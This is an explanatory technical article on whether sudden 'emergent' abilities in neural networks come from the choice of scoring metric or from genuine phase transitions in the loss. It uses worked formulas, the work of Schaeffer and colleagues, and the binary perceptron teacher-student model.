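# Sudden abilities in solvable models: jumps in the loss versus jumps made by the metric

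## What does it mean for an ability to appear suddenly?

An ability appears suddenly when a neural network's score on a task stays near chance as the network grows, or as it trains on more data or for longer, and then climbs steeply over a short range. Researchers have seen such jumps in toy networks with a single layer and in large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict the next token (a word, part of a word, or a digit). The jumps are puzzling because a language model's average prediction error, which training minimises, usually falls along a smooth curve that researchers can extrapolate.

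Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* and established the usual term. They call an ability emergent if large models have it and small ones lack it, and they add that extending the trend from the small models would not have predicted it. One case is a set of arithmetic problems, including adding three-digit numbers. OpenAI's GPT-3 models score close to zero on it across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rise clearly above chance at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Google's LaMDA models do so at 68 billion. For sums with four or five digits, GPT-3's rise comes only at 175 billion.

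Experts can misread a flat curve. GPT-3 failed at every size on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected the network's design was at fault. Google's PaLM, which has much the same design, later passed the test at 540 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues do not treat these thresholds as fixed, because better training data might lower them.

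"Emergent" also has an older meaning, which physicists and biologists use. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), in *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, call the 2022 definition the most used in the literature, but they hold that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for emergence in the older sense. They want to see a compact internal mechanism that explains the ability.

There are two main explanations of the jumps. One is that the scoring produces them. Suppose a model gets each digit of a sum right a little more often with every increase in size. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, the score will stay near zero until nearly every digit is reliable, and then rise steeply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued this about GPT-3's arithmetic in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* The effect is metric-induced sharpness, a steep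 rise that comes from applying a nonlinear scoring rule to smooth underlying progress.

The other explanation is a loss transition, in which the prediction error itself drops suddenly because the network switches from one way of doing the task to another. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) solved one such case on paper and reproduced it by training in *Phase Transitions in Attention*. Their one-layer network has to output, at each position, the token that came just before. Up to about 300 training sequences, it only averages over its whole input, and at that point its error falls abruptly. Both mechanisms may well be at work in large models. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internals of networks, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported jumps but not others.

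### Scoring a sum

Suppose a model is asked for 347 + 285, which is 632, and writes its answer from left to right, one token per digit. At each position it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct digit, and the loss on the whole answer is the average over the positions. If the correct digits 6, 3 and 2 get probabilities of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the loss is (0.105 + 0.916 + 0.223)/3, or about 0.41.

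Suppose the model writes the most likely digit each time, and in the middle position it gives a probability of 0.55 to a wrong 2. It writes 622. Its per-token accuracy, the share of tokens it gets right, is two thirds. Its exact match, which is 1 if every token is right and 0 otherwise, is 0. A slightly better model might give the correct middle digit 0.48 and the wrong one 0.50. Its loss is lower, at 0.35, but both accuracy scores are the same. If the probability of the correct digit rises to 0.52, the loss falls slightly, to 0.33, and exact match goes from 0 to 1.

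Wei and colleagues saw something similar in real models. On six tasks from BIG-Bench, a public collection of over 200 tests, the loss on the correct answer was already falling at model sizes where exact match and the other scores were flat. They still thought the metric was at best an incomplete explanation, because jumps also occur in classification tasks, which don't require the model to get a long answer entirely right.

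*Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) gives some reason to treat the single digit as the right unit for studying addition. A small transformer (the network design that most language models share) learned the digits of a sum semi-independently, each with its own loss curve. But looking at each digit separately does not guarantee smooth progress. For one digit that the study followed closely, the loss started high, dropped quickly and then levelled off, and the model improved at plain addition before it improved at using a carry.

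Two more terms come from physics. The control parameter is what the experimenter varies, such as the number of training examples or the model size. The order parameter is a number that summarises the internal state of the system and differs between its regimes. For a magnet, it is the magnetisation, which measures how much the atoms line up. For a network that adds numbers, a natural candidate is the share of its attention on the digits it has to add. Attention here means the weights that set how much each earlier token contributes to the next output.

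Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, tracked one such number in a one-layer transformer that learns to add neighbouring entries of a list. The number rose from near 0 to near 0.8 during training, and it was already rising during the loss plateau, before the loss dropped abruptly. A jump in the loss therefore doesn't prove that everything inside the network jumped with it.

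### Why no finite network can truly jump

Berti and colleagues report that accuracy on three-digit addition is 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. The rise from 8% to 80% took a thirteenfold increase in size. It looks abrupt on a logarithmic axis that spans many orders of magnitude, but gradual on a linear one. Wei and colleagues say the ability appears at 13 billion parameters, before most of the rise, when the model still gets 92 out of 100 sums wrong.

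The transition width measures how steep the rise is. It is the range of the control parameter over which the score rises from 10% to 90% of its final value. This definition doesn't specify how narrow the width must be for the rise to count as sudden, and the width also depends on which score is used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) therefore includes the sequence of models, the distribution of test questions and the metric in its definition of an ability.

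According to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Jason Wei and others defend exact match by arguing that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. This seems correct as a point about usefulness, since a calculator that gets only two of every three digits right is not much use, but it does not settle whether anything inside the model changed abruptly.

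Physicists have a stricter definition. A phase transition is a point at which some property of a system, plotted against a control parameter such as temperature, has a true jump or kink. No finite system has one, and Kadanoff (2009) explains why in *More is the Same; Phase Transitions and Mean Field Theories*. The equilibrium behaviour of a system follows from a sum with one term, exp(−H/T), for each possible arrangement of its parts, where H is the energy of the arrangement and T is the temperature. A finite sum of smooth positive terms is smooth and positive, so its logarithm is smooth too. An infinite sum can have a jump or kink. In a finite magnet, the curve only gets steeper as the number of atoms grows. The jump exists in the large-system limit, where the number of atoms goes to infinity.

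The reasoning also applies to a learner if the probability of finding it with order parameter m has the form exp(−Λs(m)), where Λ grows with the size of the system. Lavie and colleagues derive such a formula for their network. The function s(m) is an effective energy, which is low where the network fits the data without large weights.

Suppose two competing states are alike except that the new one has an effective energy lower by Δ. The odds in favour of the new state are then exp(ΛΔ) to 1, so the share of learners in it rises smoothly from 10% to 90% as Δ increases by 2 ln 9/Λ, or about 4.4/Λ. This range is 0.44 when Λ = 10 and only 0.0044 when Λ = 1,000. At Λ = 1,000 the rise looks like a vertical line on any ordinary plot, but the range reaches zero only when Λ is infinite. A single steep curve from a network of one size therefore cannot establish a true transition. Finite-size scaling,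 which studies how the curve changes with size, can help.

### One valley or two

In the limit of infinite Λ, the learner is at the lowest point of the effective energy, so the type of transition depends on how the energy's local minima move. Lavie and colleagues explain this with simple polynomials in the style of the physicist Lev Landau. In each polynomial, the coefficient r falls as the control parameter, such as the amount of data, rises.

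A second-order transition needs only this:

s(m) = (r/2)m² + (u/4)m⁴, with u positive.

While r is positive, there is one valley, at m = 0, and the network has not learned the structure that m measures. When r drops below zero, the bottom of the valley becomes a bump, and the minimum splits into two equally low points at m = ±√(−r/u). The order parameter moves away from zero continuously, but with a kink at r = 0. A loss that falls in proportion to m² would stay flat until r reaches zero and then decline linearly as r decreases further.

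For a first-order transition, two different valleys have to compete. A version with convenient numbers is

s(m) = (r/2)m² − m⁴ + ½m⁶.

For r above 4/3, the only valley is at m = 0. Below 4/3 there is a second valley farther out, along with its mirror image, and at first it is shallower than the one at m = 0. At r = 1 the valleys are equally deep, because the formula reduces to ½m²(1 − m²)², which is zero at m = 0 and m = ±1. As r falls below 1, the outer valley becomes deeper, and the lowest point jumps from 0 to 1 without taking any value in between.

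The old valley still exists until r reaches 0, however, and a learner that started there can stay in it. Such a state is called metastable, meaning that it is locally stable although a better state exists. The effective energy determines which state is best, but a training run may reach that state much later or never.

A crossover is a rapid change that stays smooth even in the large-system limit. Adding a small tilt, −hm, to the second-order formula produces one. The tilt lowers one side, so the lowest point is never exactly at zero. As r falls, the lowest point moves outward, quickly around r = 0 but without a kink, however large Λ is. On a plot from a finite system, this can look as steep as a true transition. Lavie and colleagues found all three types in the same copying task. Standard attention gave a first-order transition, and a simplified linear form gave a second-order transition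 followed by a crossover.

### Data, size and time

Researchers plot these curves against three different quantities, and a claim about one does not carry over to another.

On the data axis, each point is a separate network that has finished training on a dataset of a given size. Lavie and colleagues use this axis, as does *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (2023), which reports what it calls phase transitions in learning to add numbers of up to ten digits. On the size axis, each point is a model with a different number of parameters. Wei and colleagues plot the abilities they study against training compute and parameters. They leave out the amount of data because many model families used the same number of training examples at every size. On the time axis, the curve follows one network through training, as in the experiments of Gopalani and Hu.

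A jump during training may reflect only the route that training takes. When Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the relevant positions by ten from the start of training, a network of the same size converged sooner on the same kind of data. When they scaled that attention down, the plateau lasted longer. So the length of the plateau did not reflect a minimum amount of data or parameters that the task requires. Lavie and colleagues add that even an exact formula for how long a network takes to learn something cannot distinguish a true transition from a crossover, because both can have a well-defined timescale.

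Larger models usually get more compute as well, which complicates using size as the horizontal axis. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Wei and colleagues place the rise at 280 billion parameters for Google DeepMind's Gopher and at 70 billion for its successor Chinchilla. These sizes differ by a factor of four, but both rises come at about 5 × 10²³ operations of training compute.

Training time and the amount of data can also be hard to separate. Gopalani and Hu gave their network 256 fresh examples at every step, so longer training also meant more data, and one can't tell from the curve which of the two mattered. Separating them requires either fixing the dataset and continuing to train, or varying the amount of data and training to the end each time.

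## How can smooth per-token progress look like a jump?

The explanation that Schaeffer and colleagues give for GPT-3's jumps starts from a regularity that many teams had measured: the loss of a language model falls smoothly, roughly as a power of its size. Suppose the loss on each token of an answer falls in the same way, so that for a model with N parameters

per-token loss = c/N^a,

where c and a are positive constants. The probability of the correct token is then

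p = exp(−c/N^a).

It climbs towards 1 as N grows, without any jump. Now suppose that an answer has L tokens and that the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole answer is right is

exact match = p^L = exp(−Lc/N^a).

The table works this out for a = 0.5, with a loss of 1 at 1 billion parameters.

| Parameters | Loss per token | p | Wrong tokens in a 5-token answer | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 20 tokens |
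|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1.00 | 37% | 3.2 | 0.7% | about 0 |
| 10 billion | 0.32 | 73% | 1.4 | 21% | 0.2% |
| 100 billion | 0.10 | 90% | 0.5 | 61% | 14% |
| 1 trillion | 0.03 | 97% | 0.2 | 85% | 53% |

Each tenfold increase in size divides the loss by the same factor, about 3.2. Someone who saw only the last column might still conclude that the ability appeared between 10 billion and 100 billion parameters.

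Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration. They add that a curve can also look abrupt because a small test cannot measure the low scores of small models, and because there are often few large models to plot. The four GPT-3 models they could query ranged from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, with a 26-fold gap between the two largest, so any rise inside that gap appears as one steep line segment.

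### Three tests of the idea

For the first test, Schaeffer and colleagues gave the four GPT-3 models two kinds of problem, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance seemed to jump when the answer had four or five digits. They then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to get the right answer. This distance, about L(1 − p) in the mathematical model, improved gradually as the GPT-3 models got larger. Since the outputs were identical, only the metric can account for the difference. Roughly as the mathematical model predicts, exact match fell by a similar factor with each extra digit from one to five, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length.

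Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. If the right answer is 9724, an answer of 2724 is one token away but off by 7,000. They also point out that the agreement between model and data is only qualitative, with no error bounds or statistical tests. The second objection seems stronger. Training penalises a wrong digit according to the probability the model gave the right one, regardless of place value, so edit distance is a sensible way to test whether the model's predictions changed abruptly.

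The second test used published results from BIG-Bench. If jumps come from tasks and models, they should appear under any reasonable metric. Schaeffer and colleagues computed an "emergence score" for each combination of task, metric and model family. It divides the gap between the best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next, so it is high when most of the gain comes in one step. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed possible jumps. In a separate list of jumps that Jason Wei had annotated by hand, exact match and multiple-choice grade accounted for over 92%. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use these two metrics.

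They also took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities. The jumps disappeared, although *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that on other tests a tipping point remains under the Brier score.

Wei and colleagues had already tried other metrics on three BIG-Bench tasks in which the model writes free text. The jumps persisted under BLEU, ROUGE and BLEURT, which all give partial credit. In an appendix, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest this is because a metric can give partial credit and still change sharply. BLEU compares runs of one to four tokens with a reference answer and takes the geometric mean of the four match rates. If each token is right independently with probability p, a run of n tokens matches with probability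 p^n, and the geometric mean is about p^2.5, which is steeper than p but far less steep than p^20. BLEU also drops to zero if no run of four tokens matches. In simulations, a version of ROUGE fell sharply when the per-token error rate rose from 5% to 10%. The appendix does not cover BLEURT, so the three tasks remain a partial counterexample.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately produced jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps. They trained small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, and the average reconstruction error fell smoothly as the networks grew. Then they defined a new score, the share of test images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this score stayed near zero and then rose sharply. They got similar curves from networks that classify handwritten characters and digits when they counted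 a group of images as correct only if the network classified every image in it correctly. The formula holds exactly in the digit experiment because the images in a group are independent by design, so a network that gets one image right with probability p gets K random images right with probability p^K.

These image experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that it did so in a given language model. In the preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues called metric choice "likely wholly responsible" for emergent abilities, and Schaeffer said in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the final version, they weakened the claim to "possibly responsible for some" and added that language models may well have emergent abilities of other kinds.

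### Scores too small to see

The score on a test with n questions can only be a multiple of 1/n. If a model's true exact-match score is q, it gets every question wrong with probability (1 − q)^n. A model that gets half of all tokens right has a true score of about 1 in 1,000 on ten-token answers, if token errors are independent. On a test of 100 questions, it will score exactly zero about 91% of the time, the same score as a model with no ability at all.

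If a model gets a whole answer right with probability q, a test needs about 3/q questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer. When the model gets half the tokens right, that is about 95 questions for five-token answers, 3,000 for ten tokens and 3 million for twenty. Measuring the per-token accuracy p directly takes far fewer questions. As Schaeffer and colleagues note, n answers of L tokens give a resolution of 1/(nL) for the per-token error rate, so 100 ten-token answers provide 1,000 tokens to count.

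They checked this by generating more arithmetic problems for the GPT-3 models. On both tasks every model, including the smallest, scored above chance under exact match, and the scores rose smoothly with size when plotted on a logarithmic vertical axis. This may be their most persuasive result, because they kept the metric that produced the jump and removed only the rounding to zero.

### How steep is the curve?

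The paper does not compute the transition width, but the calculation takes only a few lines. Exact match is 10% when Lc/N^a equals ln 10, or 2.303. It is 90% when Lc/N^a equals ln(10/9), or 0.105. Between the two points, Lc/N^a has to fall by a factor of 2.303/0.105, which is about 21.9. Both L and c cancel, so N has to grow by a factor of

21.9^(1/a).

For a = 1 this is 22, for a = 0.5 it is about 480, and for a = 0.25 it is about 230,000.

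The result does not depend on the length of the answer, L. Length affects only where the rise happens, because the model size at which exact match reaches any given score is proportional to L^(1/a). In the table's example, exact match on five-token answers rises from 10% to 90% between 4.7 billion and 2.3 trillion parameters. For twenty-token answers, the same rise happens between 75 billion and 36 trillion. Both ends of the range are 16 times larger, and the curve has the same shape on a logarithmic axis.

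This is surprising, since raising p to a high power makes a steep function of p. Five-token answers need p to rise from 63% to 98%, and twenty-token answers only from 89% to 99.5%. But the per-token error rate falls as a power law in N, so the last few percentage points of p take large increases in N. In both cases the error rate has to fall by a factor of about 20, which takes the same multiple of N.

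So a smooth power law with a = 0.5 produces a rise that spans nearly three orders of magnitude in model size, about the whole range of the four GPT-3 models. The published jumps are steeper. GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition, which Berti and colleagues give as 1%, 8% and 80%, allow a rough check of whether a power law can still fit. If the formula holds, the negative logarithm of accuracy is the loss on the whole answer, and it should follow a power law. A power law with a = 0.9 that passes through the middle point gives similar scores of 0.6%, 8% and 78%. Three points are a weak test of a curve with two adjustable constants, but they show that a loss without a break could produce scores like these if the loss on the digits falls almost in inverse proportion to model size.

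The formula also limits how sharp a jump the choice of metric can explain. For exact match to go from 10% to 90% within one doubling of N, a would have to be about 4.5. The per-token loss would then fall 22-fold in that doubling, which most people would call abrupt under any metric.

Measured exponents are much smaller. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) finds that when models get 10,000 attempts at each problem, the exponents for training compute are about 0.38 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and 0.58 on the harder MATH. In the width formula, these correspond to roughly 3,000-fold and 200-fold increases in compute. The exponents are lower with fewer attempts, so the rise should be even more gradual with a single attempt. On MATH, the fitted curve also includes errors that no amount of compute removes, so the score might never reach 90%.

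Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, found curves of the same shape on real benchmarks. They ran 130 training experiments at Apple, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted

−ln(score) = A/C^α,

where C is training compute. This is the exact-match formula with C in place of N and A in place of Lc. Using only the smaller runs, they predicted scores on twelve benchmarks for models with up to 6.7 times more compute, and the average error was 2 percentage points.

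However, the good fit is not evidence that the scores come from multiplication over tokens. Several of the twelve benchmarks are multiple-choice tests that don't require a long answer, and Krajewski and colleagues say they have no mechanism to offer. They also fitted only runs that scored at least five points above chance, which excludes the part of the curve where a coming jump would be hardest to see.

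The formula p^L does not describe multiple-choice tests, which Zhao treats as a threshold on a hidden score that changes smoothly. On a single question, the grade flips from 0 to 1 when the correct option overtakes the strongest alternative. The average over many questions rises steeply only if their grades flip at similar model sizes. Suppose the sizes at which they flip follow a bell curve on a logarithmic axis. If one standard deviation is a factor of 3 in size, the average rises from 10% to 90% over a 17-fold increase in size. If it is a factor of 1.2, the same rise takes only a 1.6-fold increase. A threshold can therefore produce a much sharper rise than exact match does, provided the questions are nearly equally hard.

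### Errors that decay exponentially

The width formula assumes that the loss falls as a power of the control parameter. During training it can fall faster. Near the bottom of a simple bowl-shaped loss, for example, gradient descent shrinks the remaining error by a constant factor at every step. Suppose the per-token loss after t steps is exp(−kt). Then

exact match = exp(−L·exp(−kt)).

By the same arithmetic as before, the score passes 37% at t = ln(L)/k and takes 3.1/k steps to go from 10% to 90%, where 3.1 is the natural logarithm of 21.9. Longer answers delay the rise without making it take longer. With k = 0.01, the score for ten-token answers goes from 10% to 90% between steps 147 and 455, and the score for 10,000-token answers does so between steps 838 and 1,146. Both rises last 308 steps, but the wait before the second is nearly six times as long.

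The rise therefore gets narrower relative to its position as L grows, in proportion to 3.1/ln(L). If we measure time in units of ln(L)/k and call it u, exact match becomes exp(−L^(1−u)). As L goes to infinity, this tends to 0 for every u below 1 and to 1 for every u above 1. The limit is a true jump, even though the loss on each token follows the same smooth exponential throughout. The same product arises when L is the number of different skills instead of tokens.

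The curve looks more like a jump as the answer length L grows, but only slowly, because the ratio of the rise's width to its position depends on the logarithm of L. The ratio is 1.3 for ten tokens and 0.33 for 10,000. An answer would need more than 20 trillion tokens to bring it down to 0.1.

The power law in N is the same curve on a different axis, since 1/N^a equals exp(−a·ln N). Training has a real starting point, so it makes sense to compare the length of the rise with the wait before it. The logarithm of a model's size has no natural zero, because it shifts when parameters are counted in billions instead of single units. For model size, it is more natural to make the comparison in N itself, where the position and width of the rise grow by the same factor as L increases.

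### When token errors are correlated

In a footnote, Schaeffer and colleagues concede that token errors are not independent and defend p^L as an approximation. But a product formula does not require independence. By the rules of probability, the chance that a model samples the correct answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given that the earlier tokens are correct. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) interprets its own product formula this way. Researchers normally compute the loss given the correct earlier tokens too, so for a single question with total loss S, exact match under sampling is exactly exp(−S), however unevenly the loss is spread over the tokens.

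The error rate probably does vary between tokens. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) estimates that about 9% are key tokens, which depend on distant context or on knowledge of the world, and assigns the rest a much lower error rate. If the number of key tokens grows only as the logarithm of the answer's length, the success rate falls as a power of length rather than exponentially, and if the number stops growing, the success rate stops falling. *The Architecture of Errors* attributes most failures to a hard fraction of the key tokens, but notes that the size of this fraction can't be determined from published error counts. An answer of 1,000 tokens may therefore behave like a much shorter one, which would move the curve to smaller models without changing its width on a logarithmic axis.

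The formula goes wrong when it uses one average value of p for many different questions. Suppose a model gets 90% of tokens right on five-token answers. The formula assumes that errors are independent, so it gives an exact-match rate of 59%. The actual rate is 50% if each wrong answer contains exactly one wrong token, and 90% if every token in each wrong answer is wrong.

A less extreme example shows what bunching does to the curve. Suppose some questions are harder than others, and the per-token loss varies between them according to an exponential distribution with mean m. Averaging exp(−S) over the questions gives

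exact match = 1/(1 + Lm).

With m = 1/9, per-token accuracy is still 90%. Exact match is 64% for five tokens, close to the 59% under independence, but for fifty tokens it is 15%, where independence gives 0.5%. The two formulas hardly differ over the five answer lengths Schaeffer and colleagues examined, so the roughly geometric decline they saw is weak evidence for independence.

Varying difficulty also makes the rise more gradual. If m falls as c/N^a, going from 10% to 90% requires increasing N by a factor of 81^(1/a). For a = 0.5 that is about 6,600, compared with 480 when all questions are equally hard. Plotted against the logarithm of N, this curve is a sigmoid. *Universal scaling law* (2026) fits a sigmoid in the logarithm of compute to a family of Qwen3 models on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test. Krajewski and colleagues fitted a different formula to twelve benchmarks, including HellaSwag,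 so we evidently cannot tell from the shape of a benchmark curve whether errors are independent.

*A Model of Errors in Transformers* (Raju and Netrapalli, 2026) directly tests whether models make errors at a constant, independent rate per token. Raju and Netrapalli gave Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 a total of about 200,000 prompts across eight tasks of varying length, including addition, multiplication and reversing a list. A constant, independent rate did not fit the results well. They argue that a model uses the same slightly wrong attention weights throughout an answer, so a mistake in how it reads an early token keeps adding to the error later. In their model, an output token goes wrong when the accumulated error crosses a threshold.

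Their formula has two adjustable numbers: a noise rate r, and a number q that counts the directions in which the model can plausibly err. For q = 2 it reduces to

exact match = 1 − exp(−1/(rL²)).

With r = 0.0005, the formula gives a score of 55% at length 50. If errors were independent, with a rate chosen to give the same 55%, the score at length 10 would be 89%, whereas the formula gives almost exactly 100%. At length 100, independent errors give the higher score, 30% compared with 18%. At length 1,000, the formula gives the higher score again, 0.2% compared with 0.0007%. Under the formula, the score stays near 100% at short lengths, drops, and then declines as a power of length.

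The formula fitted nearly all the tasks. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition, but worked once the prompt prescribed a digit-by-digit method. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that the model otherwise switches methods depending on length. It is less clear from the data how strongly the errors inside the attention mechanism are correlated, because a version of the formula that treats them as uncorrelated fits equally well on average. Raju and Netrapalli prefer the correlated version because its values of q are easier to interpret.

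They varied the length of the task, not the size of the model, so applying their formula to jumps with size requires one more assumption, that r falls as a power of N. Size and length then enter only through rL², and longer tasks again shift the curve on a logarithmic axis without steepening it. The width of the rise now depends on q. To bring the score from 10% to 90%, r has to fall about 170-fold when q = 1, 22-fold when q = 2 and only 2.7-fold when q = 14. On one task, a chain of multiplications and additions, the fitted q was about 1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 14 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Correlated errors can therefore make exact match rise either more gradually or more steeply than p^L, even for two models from the same developer.

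## What is the simplest model in which the loss itself jumps?

In all the formulas so far, a score rises steeply while the loss falls smoothly. In a much older model, which physicists solved around 1990, the loss itself jumps. The model is a perceptron, a single-layer network, in which each of the N weights can only be +1 or −1. It multiplies each of its N inputs by the corresponding weight, adds the products and outputs the sign of the sum.

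A second perceptron of the same kind supplies the right answers. Physicists call it the teacher and call the learning network the student. The student trains on random inputs labelled with the teacher's outputs. Its loss is the fraction of these examples it gets wrong, and its generalization error is the fraction of new inputs it gets wrong.

The order parameter is the overlap between the teacher's weights B and the student's weights W:

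R = (B₁W₁ + B₂W₂ + … + B_N W_N)/N.

Each of the student's weights adds +1 to the sum if it matches the teacher's and −1 if it doesn't. A student with half its weights right therefore has R = 0, one with 79% right has R = 0.58, and an exact copy of the teacher has R = 1.

Lucibello and Malatesta (2025), in *Statistical Mechanics of Artificial Neural Networks*, derive the generalization error from a picture. Think of the weights as an arrow in N-dimensional space. The perceptron outputs +1 for inputs on the arrow's side of a plane at right angles to it, and −1 for inputs on the other side. If the two arrows form an angle θ, so do the two planes, and the perceptrons disagree only about inputs in the two opposite wedges between the planes. Each wedge covers a fraction θ/2π of all directions. Both arrows have length √N, so cos θ = R, and

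generalization error = arccos(R)/π.

This is 0.5 at R = 0, about 0.30 at R = 0.58 and zero at R = 1.

### One perfect student against many poor ones

Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992), in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, treat training as a random process that ends at a given student with probability proportional to exp(−E/T). Here E is the number of training examples the student gets wrong, and the temperature T sets the amount of noise. At T = 10, ten extra errors make a student e times less likely. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase transitions of neural networks*, goes through the calculation for very high noise, where it takes only a few lines.

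Let there be α examples per weight, or αN in total. At high noise a student needs many examples to learn anything, and with many examples the share it gets wrong in training is close to its generalization error. So E is about αN·arccos(R)/π. The relative probability of a single student with overlap R is then exp(−N(x/π)arccos R), where

x = α/T

is the control parameter.

The number of students with overlap R is about exp(N·s(R)), where s is the mixing entropy:

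s(R) = ln 2 − ½[(1 + R)ln(1 + R) + (1 − R)ln(1 − R)].

At R = 0 this equals ln 2, because almost all of the 2^N possible students have about half their weights right. At R = 1 it must be zero, because only one student is identical to the teacher. (Kinzel's printed formula has a plus sign in front of the bracket, which would make s largest at R = 1. Lucibello and Malatesta have the correct sign.)

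Multiplying the number of students by the probability of each gives exp(−N·f(R)), with

f(R) = (x/π)arccos R − s(R).

This is an effective energy of the kind introduced earlier, and the most likely overlap is the one that minimises f. The first term favours students with few errors, and the second favours overlaps that many students share. *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, by Haussler, Kearns and colleagues, builds a general theory of learning curves on the same trade-off, and these curves can also have phase transitions.

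For a student with 1,000 weights, we can treat T = 10 as high noise. With 16,960 examples, a student with overlap R = 0.58 gets about 5,140 of them wrong, which makes it e^514 times less likely than the perfect student. But there are about e^514 students with that overlap, so together they are about as likely as the perfect student. With 10% more examples, the odds are about e^49 to 1 in favour of the perfect student.

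The low points of f satisfy

R = tanh(x/(π√(1 − R²))),

except for the one at R = 1, where f is always zero. The table follows the other valley, the poor state, as x increases.

| x | R in the poor state | Error in the poor state | f in the poor state | More likely state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.45 | −0.456 | poor |
| 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.39 | −0.245 | poor |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.062 | poor |
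| 1.696 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0 | equal |
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.24 | +0.083 | perfect |
| 2.08 | 0.83 | 0.19 | +0.101 | perfect |

The most likely state switches at x = 1.696 (Kinzel gives 1.69). There the overlap jumps from 0.58 to 1, and the generalization error drops from 0.30 to zero. The training error is close to the generalization error in this limit, so the training loss jumps too.

The student doesn't become perfect gradually, one weight at a time, because almost-perfect students are much rarer than either perfect or poor ones. A student with one wrong weight out of 10,000 has an overlap of R = 0.9998, but its error is already 0.6%, because arccos R rises very steeply as R falls below 1. At x = 1.7, the extra errors make such a student about e^108 times less likely than the perfect one. There are only 10,000 of them, or about e^9, which is far too few to compensate.

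### Why the poor state survives the switch

The poor state remains a local minimum of f until x = 2.08, and it is metastable between 1.69 and 2.08. To get from the poor state to the perfect state, a training process that changes one weight at a time has to pass through the overlaps in between, where f is higher.

At x = 1.696 the top of this barrier is at R = 0.96, where f is 0.055 higher than in either valley. A student with 1,000 weights is therefore about e^55, or 10²⁴, times less likely to be at the top than in the poor state, and in practice it never crosses. At x = 2 the barrier has shrunk to 0.0054 and the factor to about 200, and at x = 2.08 the barrier is gone.

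This produces hysteresis, meaning the state depends on the direction from which the system arrived. If we start with an untrained student and increase x, by adding examples or lowering the temperature, then for large N the error declines slowly to 0.19 at x = 2.08 and only then drops to zero. If we start with the perfect student and lower x by raising the temperature, the error can remain zero far below x = 1.69, because the valley at R = 1 exists at every positive x. At x = 1, one student may have an error of 0.39 and the other an error of zero, although they have the same number of weights, examples per weight and temperature.

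A student's failure to learn the rule at x = 1.9 is therefore not evidence that the data are insufficient. The perfect state has most of the probability there, but the student may not have had time to reach it.

### How sharp is the jump in a finite network?

With unlimited time to cross the barrier, a finite student would sometimes be in one state and sometimes in the other. The odds of perfect to poor are exp(N·f), where f is the value in the poor state. When x changes a little, this value changes in proportion to the error, which is 0.303 at the switch. So near the switch

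odds of perfect to poor = exp(0.303·N·(x − 1.696)).

As in the earlier example of two competing states, the exponent has to increase by 2 ln 9, or 4.39, so the transition width in x is

4.39/(0.303·N), or about 14.5/N.

With 100 weights the width is 0.145, and with 10,000 it is 0.00145.

This ignores a constant in front of the exponential. Including it multiplies the total weight of the students in the poor valley by about 1.27, which moves the midpoint up by 0.8/N and doesn't change the width.

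Variation between datasets matters more. The calculation treats all datasets of the same size as alike, which is right only if the noise is very high. At a fixed temperature, the switch comes a little earlier for datasets that happen to contain more examples that poor students get wrong. Its position therefore varies between datasets by an amount of order 1/√N, which is much more than 1/N in a large network. A curve averaged over many datasets would be broader than 14.5/N, although the curve for each dataset is still that narrow.

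### Without noise

At zero temperature, training picks a student at random from those that get every training example right. The number of examples per weight, α, is then the only control parameter. Györgyi, and separately Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), found that the jump to perfect generalization still occurs. Lucibello and Malatesta place it at about α = 1.245.

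A counting argument gives a rough idea of why. A student with overlap R agrees with the teacher on a random input with probability 1 − arccos(R)/π, so it fits all αN examples with that probability raised to the power αN. Multiplied by the number of such students, this gives an expected number of

exp(N[s(R) + α ln(1 − arccos(R)/π)]).

When α exceeds 1.448, the bracket is negative for every R between 0 and 1, so we expect no imperfect student to survive. Lyuu and Rivin, in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, proved that the expected number of such students grows exponentially with N up to this threshold and vanishes above it.

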